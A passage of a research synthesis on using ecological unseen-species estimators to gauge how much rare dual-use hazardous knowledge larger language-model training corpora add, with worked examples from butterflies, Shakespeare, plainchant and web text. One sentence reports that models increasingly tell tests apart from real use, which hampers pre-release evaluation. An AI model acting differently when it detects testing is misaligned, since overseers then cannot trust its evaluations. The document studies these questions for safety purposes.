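# Estimating how much rare hazardous knowledge larger training corpora will surface

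## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, called the training corpus, which supplies most of its information about the world. Corpora have grown many times over since 2023. The extra text may mostly repeat what earlier corpora held, or it may keep adding rare material, including some that could help a person do serious harm. Ecologists have worked for decades on the same kind of problem, using the number of nights they have trapped and the species they have caught to estimate how many more species they would find if they kept trapping. Linguists borrowed these methods to estimate how many words an author knew but never used. Whether the methods also work for hazardous text in a training corpus is a newer and much less settled question.

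### Pretraining and the size of corpora

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in stretches. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody marks which facts matter, so grammar, chemistry and football scores can all end up in the parameters if they help with the prediction. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and to decline some requests.

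*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth of Meta's training corpora from about 1 trillion tokens for Llama 1 in 2023 to as many as 40 trillion for the Llama 4 models in 2025. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and reports that Alibaba's Qwen team increased its corpus from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek (2026) trained its two V4 models on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens.

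The 40 trillion figure is for Llama 4 Scout; a sibling model, Maverick, was trained on about 22 trillion tokens. Both figures come from Meta's model card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, and cover "multimodal data", which includes images as well as text. Text alone has therefore grown less than fortyfold, but Meta has not disclosed by how much. Meta also announced a data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of the public documents, explains that this number appears in a passage about a third model, Behemoth.

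Token totals also include repeats, so a developer who trains on the same text twice counts it twice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents from a corpus and then went through the remainder slightly more than once, so that every model in the comparison saw 550 billion tokens.

Outsiders can rarely check what the tokens are. Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on openness, gave Meta no points on disclosure of its main public datasets, mix of languages, mix of subjects or third-party access to the data. Open corpora are easier to study, though their size is still a problem. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) audited ten of them in *What's In My Big Data?* and found a great deal of previously undocumented duplicate, synthetic and low-quality text.

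### Dual-use knowledge

Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Biological laboratory methods are the standard example, and parts of chemistry and computer security also qualify. This knowledge is hard to separate from the rest of science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states, "Scientific knowledge is commonly dual-use."

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is one attempt to measure how much hazardous knowledge is public. It used the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints, papers posted before peer review, from 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5 percent. A language model then scored the 1,000 most recent of these against categories drawn mostly from government oversight rules, and 232 (23 percent) reached the threshold on at least one category. Because these papers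 had already matched a keyword, the 23 percent is not a rate for biology as a whole. The model's scores were also not checked by people on a large scale, and on several categories they were inconsistent from one run to the next. Still, whatever the scores measure, they were much lower for the preprints the filter excluded, which were most of the total. A random 500 of these averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.16 for those inside the keyword set.

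### Two ways for a corpus to grow

An accumulation curve, a term from ecology, plots the number of distinct things in a corpus against its size. If new text mostly repeats known material, the curve flattens. If new text keeps adding rare material, the curve keeps climbing, perhaps slowly, for as long as the corpus grows.

Kazdan and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, which are documents that repeat another document's content in different words or another language. They found that close matches in meaning accumulate faster in very large corpora than expected from the trend in smaller ones.

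The two possibilities conflict less than they seem to. If a developer added ten trillion tokens and 99.9 percent of them repeated familiar material, the rest would still be ten billion tokens of new text. The risk of misuse may depend on that absolute amount rather than on the share of text that is new. Repetition can also add to the risk, because a model that fails to learn a rare fact from one document may learn it from another copy.

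The answer matters first to people who filter data, which means removing selected documents or tokens from a corpus before training. No filter catches everything. If larger corpora mostly repeat the hazardous content of smaller ones, the documents a filter misses today look much like those it missed last year, and a developer can study them once and improve the filter. But if growth keeps adding new hazardous content, each larger corpus contains items unlike the examples the developer used to build the filter. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) list shared filters for weapons-relevant content among the priorities for biological and chemical security. For models whose parameters anyone can download, they call training data curation the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

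People who test models for misuse also worry that rare additions to the corpus could give a model hazardous knowledge that their tests miss, because a test has a limited number of questions and its writers choose them from what they already know to be dangerous. Even without this problem, testing has left uncertainty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also reports that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

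### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People arguing about this subject often conflate four different things, and they easily mistake a study of one for a study of another.

| Quantity | How researchers get at it |
|---|---|
| What is in the corpus | Search, count and compare documents |
| What the model learns | Train models on known text, then probe what they retained |
| What the model will state when asked | Put questions to a finished model and grade the answers |
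| What a person could accomplish with it | Compare people who have the model's help with people who do not |

A corpus can contain facts that a model trained on it doesn't retain, as DeepSeek's two V4 models show. DeepSeek trained them on almost the same amount of text, but one has 1.6 trillion parameters and the other 284 billion. The smaller model does worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size.

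What a model has learned also differs from what it will state. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", with later training bringing them out in a form people can use. A model may hold a fact but not state it, either because its developer trained it to refuse or because the question did not elicit it. A model can also state information that was missing from its training corpus if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on a corpus without dual-use biology. Those models lacked the knowledge when asked, but they could still work with such information when it was provided, for instance through a search tool.

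The last gap is the widest and the least well measured. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports Bengio and colleagues' finding that general-purpose systems can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including laboratory instructions. How much this raises real-world risk remains substantially uncertain, because practical barriers still stand between the information and a working weapon. Sharma and colleagues express the same reservation about their preprints, since their count maps what information is available and does not measure what anyone could do with it.

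### What plays the part of a species

An ecologist who nets a thousand butterflies and finds thirty species represented by a single specimen each has good reason to think there are other species not yet caught. The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn belongs to a kind not yet seen. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains, statisticians estimate it by the share of the sample made up of singletons, which are kinds seen exactly once. In the butterfly sample, the estimate is thirty in a thousand, or 3 percent.

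With butterflies, biologists have already decided what a species is. With text somebody has to choose, and the choice can decide the result.

Words are an easy unit to count. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) treats each distinct word in Shakespeare as a species, after merging capital and small letters and tidying the punctuation. But a modern corpus soon covers nearly all the relevant words, so word coverage is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the subject. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that samples of 60 billion tokens from three web corpora each contained at least 99.98 percent of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Models of the same size trained on those samples still scored anywhere from 61 to 74 percent on the questions.

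Documents are closer to what a filter handles, but counting them can overstate or understate how much distinct content a corpus holds. An article and its translation count as two documents even though their content is the same. Kazdan and colleagues found that weaker models learn quite different things from such a pair, while more capable models learn nearly the same thing from each, so the number of effectively distinct documents depends on the model. A single document can also hold several things worth counting. Rathi and Radford point out that models pick up abilities from short passages inside otherwise unrelated text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, acquired some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages, which a count of French documents would have missed.

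A fact is closer to what people worry about. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) works at this level, measuring the diversity of models' output by the distinct claims it makes about the world. This requires deciding when two sentences make the same claim. Procedures are even harder to count. Each step of a bread recipe appears in thousands of places, but the full sequence, with the right times and temperatures, may appear in only one. If so, the recipe is a singleton when counted as a whole, even though its individual steps are common.

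Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, show how much the estimated number of kinds can depend on how finely one sorts. They collected 180 short instructions that improve a model's performance for each of five tasks. They first treated two instructions as the same kind only if they shared at least half their words. Nearly every instruction then counted as a new kind, and the supply looked endless. When they lowered the threshold to a quarter of the words, the estimated total for the same instructions became finite, ranging from about 191 kinds for one task to about 550 for another. They conclude that whether the supply runs out depends on how finely one sorts, not on the task.

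A second warning in the same appendix is that the estimate depends on who does the collecting. For one task, the estimated total was 337 kinds when a small model proposed the instructions and 1,061 when a much stronger model did. Training corpora have the same problem, because developers seldom enlarge them by drawing more text at random from the same source. The added text often comes from a different source, and the original corpus is then a poor guide to what it contains. The Qwen team grew its corpus with a particular focus on breadth of knowledge, coding and mathematics. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of them from a single family of public datasets.

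### No direct estimate exists in public

Searches of arXiv and the wider web up to December 2026 found no study that applies an unseen-species estimator to hazardous content in a training corpus. The nearest published case is *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which applies one to model outputs, such as the names of theorems and diseases. Sharma and colleagues searched directly for dual-use material and counted what was present, but did not estimate how much a larger collection would add. *Forking* (2026) tested the singleton formula on ordinary training text, where the "species" were the different tokens that follow a given short context. The formula's estimates were a respectable 6 to 14 percent below the true rate of new continuations. However, the test used common fragments of language, which are very different from a rare laboratory method.

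The absence of such an estimate is not very surprising. Making one would require access to a large corpus, a dependable way to recognize hazardous text in it, and a rule for deciding when two passages contain the same hazardous information. Developers mostly keep their corpora closed, and there is no agreed rule.

The available evidence comes from separate literatures. Ecologists and linguists have tested the estimators on species and words. Other groups have measured repetition on the web, how often a fact must appear in training data before a model learns it, the effects of filtering a subject out of that data, or whether a model's help changes what a novice can do. These studies used different corpora, models and units, so applying a figure from one literature to another needs justification.

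## How unseen kinds are estimated, from butterflies to Shakespeare's words

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya. He had counted how many species he caught once, how many he caught twice, and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reprint the start of his table:

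| Times caught | Number of species |
|---|---|
| 1 | 118 |
| 2 | 74 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 20 |
| 8 | 19 |
| 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 11 | 12 |
| 12 | 14 |
| 13 | 6 |
| 14 | 12 |
| 15 | 6 |

The more common species come after the fifteenth row. R Documentation's *corbet*, a help page for statistical software that includes the data, lists the whole catch as 620 species and 9,031 butterflies.

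Corbet's question was about the species he had never caught, which have no row in the table. Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The relation between the number of species and the number of individuals*, looked for a curve that would describe such tables. For the rarer species, the counts lay fairly close to a hyperbola, in which half as many species are caught twice as once, and a third as many are caught three times. Corbet wrote the part of the paper on butterflies, Williams wrote the part on insects from a light trap in England, and Fisher and colleagues devoted a third part to a theoretical distribution of abundance. According to Deng and Smith (2016), in *Estimating the number of species to attain sufficient representation*, Fisher assumed that abundances follow a gamma distribution, a standard family of smooth curves.

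Assuming a curve lets one calculate the missing row from the others, but the answer then depends heavily on the curve chosen. Deng and Smith point out that quite different curves can fit one sample equally well and still give very different extrapolations. By 1953, I. J. Good had found that Fisher's curve fitted some of Williams's moth counts well but gave quite the wrong value for a standard measure of how unevenly the species were distributed.

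### Why singletons carry the information

Good found a method that doesn't need the curve. *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) traces it to his wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where breaking codes depended heavily on judging probabilities. The obvious estimate of the probability of a kind that appears r times in a sample of N items is r/N. This gives zero to every kind missing from the sample, so it overstates the total probability of the kinds that were seen. The total probability of the unseen kinds is called the missing mass, and Good's 1953 paper estimates it as the number of singletons (kinds seen exactly once) divided by the sample size.

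The formula works because any butterfly in Corbet's collection could have been the last one he caught. That last butterfly would have been a new species only if it was a singleton, meaning the collection held no other specimen of its species. Of the 9,031 butterflies, 118 were singletons, so a butterfly picked at random as the last catch would have been new with probability 118/9,031, or 1.3 percent. The next butterfly Corbet might catch has almost the same chance of being new, since his sample has grown by only one specimen.

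The argument holds however abundant each species is, as long as the catches are independent draws from a population that stays the same. Any butterfly in the sample is then equally likely to have been caught last.

Speech and text don't meet that condition, since people talk about one subject for a while and then move to another. The linguistics course notes *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* include a test on transcribed conversation. The first 100,000 words contained 5,978 distinct words, of which 2,748 occurred once, so the formula predicts 2,748 new words in the next 100,000. The transcripts had 2,510. A lower count is expected, because the chance of meeting a new word falls as one reads on. At the next two steps, however, the formula underestimated the number of new words, by 6 and then about 10 percent. Over the whole corpus of 23.7 million words, it underestimated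 by an average of 14 new words per 100,000. New subjects kept bringing in new vocabulary slightly faster than random drawing would have. The estimate is still good for most purposes, and it requires only counting.

Statisticians have since improved slightly on Good's formula. *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) showed that singletons over sample size is just the first term of a longer alternating sum, which also uses the doubletons (kinds seen exactly twice), the kinds seen three times, and so on. The full sum equals the expected missing mass apart from a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. But it doesn't work better than Good's formula, because its variance is too high. It is right on average over many samples but can be far off on any one of them. Lee and Böhme therefore wrote a program that uses the sample to search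 for estimators that balance bias against variance. When the sample had at least as many items as there were kinds, these estimators had a lower mean squared error than Good's in over 93 percent of runs, and the error was roughly 80 percent of his.

Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, studied the related task of dividing probability among individual kinds. Their method beat Good–Turing on English text and US census surnames, and it avoids the hand-tuned smoothing that Good–Turing needs.

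### Predicting the next two years

The missing mass applies only to the next catch, but Corbet wanted to know about the next two years. If his 1.3 percent rate held for another 9,031 butterflies, he would find 118 new species. But the rate would fall as he caught more, because a species is new only the first time he catches it.

Good and George Toulmin worked out the correction in 1956. Write Φ₁ for the number of singletons, Φ₂ for the doubletons and so on, and let t, the extrapolation factor, be the size of the additional sample divided by the size of the one already taken. Then

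new kinds ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − t⁴Φ₄ + …

The derivation is short. Suppose that two years of trapping yields, on average, λ specimens of some species. If catches are random, the chance of missing it in the first two years is e^(−λ), and the chance of catching at least one in a further period t times as long is 1 − e^(−tλ). A species counts as a new discovery if both things happen, so one multiplies the two. Writing the second factor as a power series turns the product into

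tλe^(−λ) − t²(λ²/2)e^(−λ) + t³(λ³/6)e^(−λ) − …

Here λe^(−λ) is the chance of catching the species exactly once in the first two years, (λ²/2)e^(−λ) is the chance of catching it exactly twice, and so on. Summing each term over all species gives the expected number of species caught once, twice, and so on. The trapper can replace these expected numbers with the counts from the table, without knowing any species' λ.

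For a second trip as long as the first, t is 1 and the powers of t make no difference. One adds the odd rows of Corbet's table, which come to 255 species, and subtracts the even rows, which come to 180:

(118 + 44 + 29 + …) − (74 + 24 + 22 + …) = 255 − 180 = 75

Corbet could therefore expect about 75 new species in two more years, about 45 in the first (t = 0.5) and only about 30 in the second.

For a long time it was unclear how far to trust the estimate of 75 new species, but *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) now derives a prediction interval. At t = 1 the variance is the number of species already seen plus the number predicted, here 620 + 75 = 695, so the standard deviation is about 26 and the 95 percent interval runs from 23 to 127 new species. This interval assumes that each butterfly is caught independently. Eriksson thinks it more plausible that a trapper catches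 them in daily batches, with species from the same habitat arriving together, which makes the error larger.

When t is at most 1, a different formula would not help much. Eriksson proves that in this range, no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error less than half that of Good and Toulmin's estimator.

The series becomes unreliable above t = 1. Each term has a higher power of t than the last, so the small, noisy counts in the lower rows get very large weights. The table below gives the sum for Corbet's data with and without the fifteenth row.

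| Extra trapping | t | First 14 rows | All 15 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| Two years | 1 | 69 | 75 |
| Four years | 2 | −188,220 | 8,388 |

The whole difference between the last two numbers comes from the six species that Corbet caught fifteen times each. One more such species would have raised the four-year forecast by another 32,768.

### A minimum for the total

One can also ask how many species exist that Corbet missed, however long it would take to find them. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao gave a formula, which ecologists call Chao1, that needs only two rows of Corbet's table:

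unseen kinds ≥ Φ₁² ÷ 2Φ₂

For the butterflies, this is 118² ÷ (2 × 74) = 13,924 ÷ 148, or about 94 unseen species, which makes at least 714 in all. This is consistent with the 75, which is a forecast of how many new species Corbet would meet in two more years.

If every species were equally common, the formula would be exact. With λ expected specimens per species, the expected number of singletons is λ times the number of unseen species, and the expected number of doubletons is λ²/2 times the number of unseen species. Squaring the number of singletons and dividing by twice the number of doubletons cancels λ and leaves the number of unseen species.

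The formula gives too low an estimate when species vary in abundance, as real species do. If a forest has 100 species that a trapper catches on average once each, and 100 rarer ones that he catches 0.1 times each, he should expect to miss 127 of the 200. He should also expect about 46 singletons and 19 doubletons, and from those counts Chao1 estimates that he missed only 56 species. Nearly all the doubletons come from the more common group, so the formula treats the unseen species as if they were about that common too.

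For the same reason, no formula can give a maximum without further assumptions. If a thousand species each made up one butterfly in a billion, a catch of 9,031 would almost certainly include none of them. The minimum holds only on average, so an unlucky sample can produce an estimate above the true number.

### Shakespeare's vocabulary

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied these ideas to language in 1976. Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. He used 14,376 of these distinct words once and 4,343 twice. Singletons make up nearly half of his recorded vocabulary, compared with 19 percent of Corbet's species.

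The Good-Toulmin series predicts that a newly discovered set of Shakespeare's writings, equal in length to the known works, would contain about 11,430 words he had not used before. Efron and Thisted also estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that never appear in the known works, which would more than double his recorded vocabulary. Like Chao's estimate, this is a minimum.

In 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor attributed a newly found poem of 429 words to Shakespeare. Thisted and Efron used it to test their method in a 1987 paper, treating the poem as a second sample with t of about 0.0005. At that size only the first term of the series matters, and it predicts 7.0 new words (429/884,647 × 14,376). The poem has nine, a difference well within chance. Many scholars nevertheless reject the attribution, and another poet of the period might have produced a similar count. The poem also tests the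 method only in the easiest case, since it would enlarge the sample by a twentieth of a percent.

### How far ahead a prediction can reach

Efron and Thisted also wanted forecasts for t above 1, so they reduced the weights on the later terms of the series. Researchers in many fields used their version for decades, and it worked well in practice, but nobody had proved how large its errors could be.

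Orlitsky and colleagues supplied the proof and a simple explanation of what the weights do. Cutting the series off at a fixed term removes the runaway terms, but makes the estimate too high or too low depending on the cutoff, as the table above shows. These errors tend to alternate in sign from one cutoff to the next, so choosing the cutoff at random and averaging over all the choices largely cancels them. This averaging is called smoothing, and Efron and Thisted's weights are one instance of it.

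At t = 2, in the version with the best guarantee, the cutoff for Corbet's data is the number of heads in five tosses of a fair coin. The singletons keep 31/32 of their weight, which is the chance of at least one head. The doubletons keep 26/32, the next three counts keep 16/32, 6/32 and 1/32, and higher counts keep none. The forecast for four more years of trapping is then about 121 new species, compared with about 136 using Efron and Thisted's weights. Both numbers are believable, unlike 8,388, but the gap between them shows that the choice of weights affects the answer.

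Orlitsky and colleagues proved that their smoothed estimators can predict reliably for t up to the order of log n, where n is the size of the first sample, and that no estimator can do better for every possible population. Increasing the first sample from a million items to a trillion only doubles log n, so the estimators can predict about twice as far ahead, measured in multiples of the first sample's size.

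Training corpora have already grown by factors in this range. If tokens are the sample, t is about 1.6 for the Qwen team's expansion of its corpus for Qwen2.5, and at most 39 for Meta's expansion from Llama 1 to Llama 4.

For rare material, the way the guarantee measures error matters even more than the limit on t. Orlitsky and colleagues express the error as a fraction of the number of items added, because in principle every added item could be a new kind. If only one added item in a thousand is new, an error of 1 percent on their scale is ten times the quantity being estimated. The guarantee covers the worst possible population, and results on ordinary ones are often much better, but the guarantee is still a poor basis for a claim about a tiny fraction of a large corpus.

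Deng and Smith show how accurate forecasts can be when the population is easier to estimate. They simulated 100,000 species, drew samples of about 180,000 individuals, and forecast the accumulation curve out to twenty times that size. Their method, which replaces the unstable series with a ratio of two polynomials, had overall errors of between 3 and 7 percent on three kinds of population. Forecasting was easier in one of these because the rarest species already had about an 18 percent chance of appearing in the first sample, and a sample twenty times larger would contain nearly all the species.

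Error bars are also hard to get right at this range. Eriksson drew random samples of about 1,000 words from *Hamlet* and forecast how many new words would appear in a further sample five times as large. The smoothed estimator's nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true number only 15 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for Eriksson's own estimator, which minimizes a bound on the worst-case error.

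That success depended on random drawing. Eriksson also tried the estimators on messages from a social network, once in the order people sent them and once after shuffling. The results looked completely different, and good performance on the shuffled messages did not carry over to the original order.

### Curves that flatten and curves that keep rising

To look further ahead than log n, one has to assume something about the rare kinds, and the usual assumption comes from the study of language. Zipf's law holds that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank: the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to k^(−α), with α close to 1. Heaps' law describes how vocabulary grows with the length of a text:

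V = KN^β

V is the number of distinct words, N is the length of the text, and K and β are constants fitted to the data, with β between 0 and 1.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives Heaps' law from Zipf's under broad conditions, with β = 1/α. Intuitively, a word with a frequency of one in a million usually takes about a million words to appear, so a text of N words contains most of the words more frequent than one in N and few of the rest. Under Zipf's law, these more frequent words are those ranked up to about N^(1/α), so vocabulary grows roughly as N^(1/α). Real text fits the derivation loosely. Dębowski notes that simple estimates from novel-length texts give α of about 1 and β of about 0.8, whereas β would be 1 under the formula.

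Under Heaps' law, vocabulary grows without limit as a text gets longer, though new words make up a shrinking share of the text. With the exponent β at 0.8, a text forty times as long has about nineteen times the vocabulary.

Singletons can be used to check whether a collection follows Heaps' law. Under the law, new kinds arrive at a rate of βV/N per item. Good's estimate of the same rate is the number of singletons divided by N. If both are right, singletons must make up a constant share β of all the kinds found so far. If the curve flattens instead, the share falls toward zero, because singletons are seen a second time faster than new kinds are found.

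Eriksson forecasts the number of new kinds by multiplying the number seen so far by (1 + t)^β − 1, where β is the singleton share. Corbet's share is 118/620, or 0.19, which gives 87 new species at t = 1, close to the 75 from the Good-Toulmin series. At t = 10 it gives 359. If the true number of unseen species were Chao's minimum of 94, the curve would have levelled off long before then. Data from two years of trapping cannot distinguish these outcomes, since they differ at t = 1 by much less than the error bars. In Eriksson's tests on real collections, forecasts that assumed a power law were not consistently better than those that assumed nothing, even at large t.

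In the conversation transcripts, the singleton share was 46 percent after 100,000 words, 43 percent after 200,000 and 41 percent after 300,000. This slow decline suggests a curve that bends slightly below Heaps' law. Fontanelli and Li (2026), in *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law*, found the same bend in most of twenty books. Heaps' law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but a gentle curve fitted their books better. Their fit for *War and Peace* implies that the exponent falls from about 0.73 after the first thousand words to 0.44 at the end of the book.

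One exception was Pliny's *Natural History*, which resembles an encyclopedia and has a sudden jump in vocabulary partway through. Fontanelli and Li suggest that its changing topics may be the reason. The corrected formula is also unreliable for very large collections. Under the *War and Peace* fit, the vocabulary would start to shrink at about eight billion words, which is impossible.

Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, explain both kinds of curve as stages of one process. While a sample is very small, almost every item is a new kind, so the count of kinds rises in a straight line. Heaps' law describes the long middle stage. Once even the rarest kind has appeared, the curve goes flat. On this account, a power law needs no special mechanism, because sampling from any population with a few common kinds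 and very many rare ones will produce one for a while.

They compared the account with data on language, microbes, ecology, genetics and human activities. Only the financial and genetic datasets, for which researchers already know almost all the kinds, reached the flat stage. In the other datasets, the count was still climbing when the data ran out, which would happen whether the total was slightly larger than the count or a thousand times larger.

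## How the estimates fare on plainchant and web text

About 30,000 medieval manuscripts of Gregorian chant, the plainsong of the Latin church, still exist. Scholars have been indexing them in a database called Cantus since the 1980s, recording the year of indexing for many manuscripts. The database shows how many chants appear only once or twice, and the indexing years show whether new chants became scarcer as the collection grew. In *Knowing when to stop*, Hajič and Moss (2025) used 464,532 Cantus records entered up to 2020 to estimate how much of the repertoire is still missing.

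### A catalogue of chants

Every chant in Cantus has an identification number, and the editors decide which variants share one. Hajič and Moss treated each number as a species and each manuscript as a sample. They recorded only whether a chant appears in a manuscript, because they reasoned that repeated use in one church does not make a chant more likely to turn up in another. A chant that one church used five times a year and no other church used is therefore a singleton.

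They then applied Chao1, which gives a minimum number of unseen kinds, to each genre. That minimum sets a maximum for coverage, the share of the repertoire already in the catalogue. For the Divine Office, the clergy's daily round of prayer, 241 manuscripts contain 25,805 distinct chants, and the formula gives at least 20,661 more, so coverage is at most 56 percent. For the Mass, it is at most 69 percent.

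| Genre | Manuscripts | Distinct chants | Unseen, at least | Coverage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsory verses | 214 | 8,163 | 8,108 | 50% |
| Responsories | 213 | 5,099 | 4,121 | 55% |
| Antiphons | 231 | 11,158 | 8,450 | 57% |
| Graduals | 90 | 154 | 56 | 73% |
| Offertories | 43 | 158 | 37 | 81% |
| Offertory verses | 13 | 263 | 29 | 90% |
| Communion verses | 4 | 154 | 686 | 18% |

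Most of the major genres lie between 50 and 80 percent. The offertory verses are higher because few of them are singletons, even though their 13 manuscripts come from all over Latin Europe. Hajič and Moss link this to churches no longer using these verses after the thirteenth century. The figure for communion verses deserves little weight because it rests on four manuscripts.

The exact percentages are a little uncertain too. A companion paper, *The Rest is Silence* (Moss, Hajič and colleagues, 2025), lists 4,714 singletons and 1,542 doubletons among the antiphons. From these counts, Chao's formula gives about 7,200 unseen antiphons, not 8,450, so the two figures probably come from different ways of counting.

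The growth of the catalogue is more informative. If the cataloguers had been drawing chants at random from a fixed repertoire, the share of new ones should have fallen over the years. Hajič and Moss calculated this share for each year from 1993 to 2020 and found that it stayed at about 5 percent, so the accumulation curve is nearly a straight line. With at most 28 yearly points, they could have missed a modest decline. But the whole corpus has one distinct chant for every 17 records, or 6 percent, so the share cannot have fallen very far.

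The steady 5 percent rate of new chants per record suggests that the coverage bounds are loose. At that rate, cataloguers would find the Chao1 minimum number of missing chants in about 430,000 more records, fewer than the corpus already contains. They have indexed only around 1 percent of the surviving manuscripts, so unless the rate drops sharply soon, the number of missing chants must be far above the minimum.

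### New sources and more of the same

One possible reason the rate did not fall is that the repertoire is so large that the catalogue still covers only a small part of it. Another is that the cataloguers kept moving on to different kinds of manuscript. Moss and colleagues note that a manuscript's choice of chants often shows where it comes from. Hajič and Moss left geography out of their model and treated a repertoire that changed over several centuries as fixed.

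This matters for estimators that assume one unchanging population. In an invented example, a cook collects 1,000 soup recipes from the letters page of a newspaper in a fishing town and sorts them into 80 kinds, of which 12 appear once and 9 appear twice. Good's formula gives a 1.2 percent chance that the next recipe will be a new kind, and Chao1 gives a lower bound of 8 unseen kinds.

Suppose the cook collects another 1,000 recipes from the same newspaper. She should expect fewer than 12 new kinds, and she might find 7. If she collects them from a newspaper in a mountain town instead, she might find 45, since people there make chestnut and barley soups that nobody in the fishing town sends in. The forecast is the same for both samples because they are the same size, so t is 1 for each. It is wrong for the mountain town because it uses the fishing town's singletons to predict what people cook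 in the mountains.

If the cook moves to a new region after every 1,000 recipes, and each region has about 45 soups of its own, new kinds will make up 4.5 percent of every batch until she runs out of regions. Her accumulation curve will be almost straight, like the chant curve, even though she had found nearly all the soups in each newspaper before leaving it. She can't distinguish this from a single endless supply of soups by the total alone, but she could by going back to the first newspaper and checking whether it still has new kinds.

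Moss and colleagues report a real case of the same problem. The RISM database lists musical sources held by 2,933 institutions, mostly libraries and archives, and names 48,524 composers. Moss and colleagues applied Chao1 first to the ten largest institutions, then to larger groups.

| Institutions | Composers found | Estimated total, at least | Coverage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest | 20,778 | 32,989 | 63% |
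| 100 largest | 34,090 | 53,561 | 64% |
| All 2,933 | 48,524 | 78,432 | 62% |

The estimate from the ten largest institutions is about 15,500 composers below the number already in the full database. It is still a valid minimum, but it would have been a badly wrong forecast. The coverage figure is almost the same in every row, so readers could not have detected the shortfall from it. Moss and colleagues conclude that the big libraries do not sample the same set of composers as the small ones.

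The estimator did well in another of their case studies, where the draws really were random. They compared six editions of Beethoven's seven Bagatelles, Op. 33, and sorted 38,785 differences in the printed notation into 81 types. Random samples of 5,000 differences contained 66 types on average, and Chao1 estimated a total of 76. With samples of 10,000, it estimated 80.

They also tried one Bagatelle at a time. From a tenth of the differences in a piece, they could estimate its number of types to within about 5 percent. But no piece has more than 54 types, so even a complete study of one would have missed at least 27 others. A piece without triplets, for instance, cannot show how editors disagree about printing them.

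### Repetition within a source

The assumption of random drawing also fails within a single source, as it did in the conversation transcripts. *Forking*, the October 2026 paper mentioned earlier for its test of the singleton formula, is mainly about models that train repeatedly on the same text. The test, in an appendix, used two shards, or separately stored parts, of a shuffled public pretraining dataset. The researchers counted which tokens follow each context of two or three tokens in one shard of 49.7 million tokens. They used these counts to predict how often, in the second shard, a context from the first would be followed by a token that had not followed it there.

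The estimate uses the same argument as Corbet's last butterfly. The estimate for contexts seen once comes from contexts seen twice, by removing either occurrence and checking whether the token after it also followed the other. For two-token contexts, this gives a 70 percent chance that the next token is new, but the rate in the second shard was 79 percent. For three-token contexts, the estimate was 67 percent and the true rate was 78 percent.

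The share of new continuations fell by about 40 percent for each tenfold increase in how often a context had appeared. The estimates followed this pattern closely for contexts that occurred up to 1,000 times, but they were too low throughout. A difference between the two shards is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because a similar one appeared when the researchers split a single shard in two.

Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, had found the same kind of error using a million words of English. He attributed this to language being "clumpy", meaning that a word is more likely to occur if it has occurred recently. A web page about a rare orchid will probably name it several times, so the name is not a singleton in a count of tokens, even if only one page mentions it. This clustering leaves fewer singletons than independent draws would, so the formula gives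 too little probability to what is still unseen.

Hajič and Moss avoided this problem by counting manuscripts instead of occurrences. Counting pages would avoid it for the orchid, but would not help with the mountain soups, which do not appear in the first newspaper at all.

### Predicting the number of word sequences

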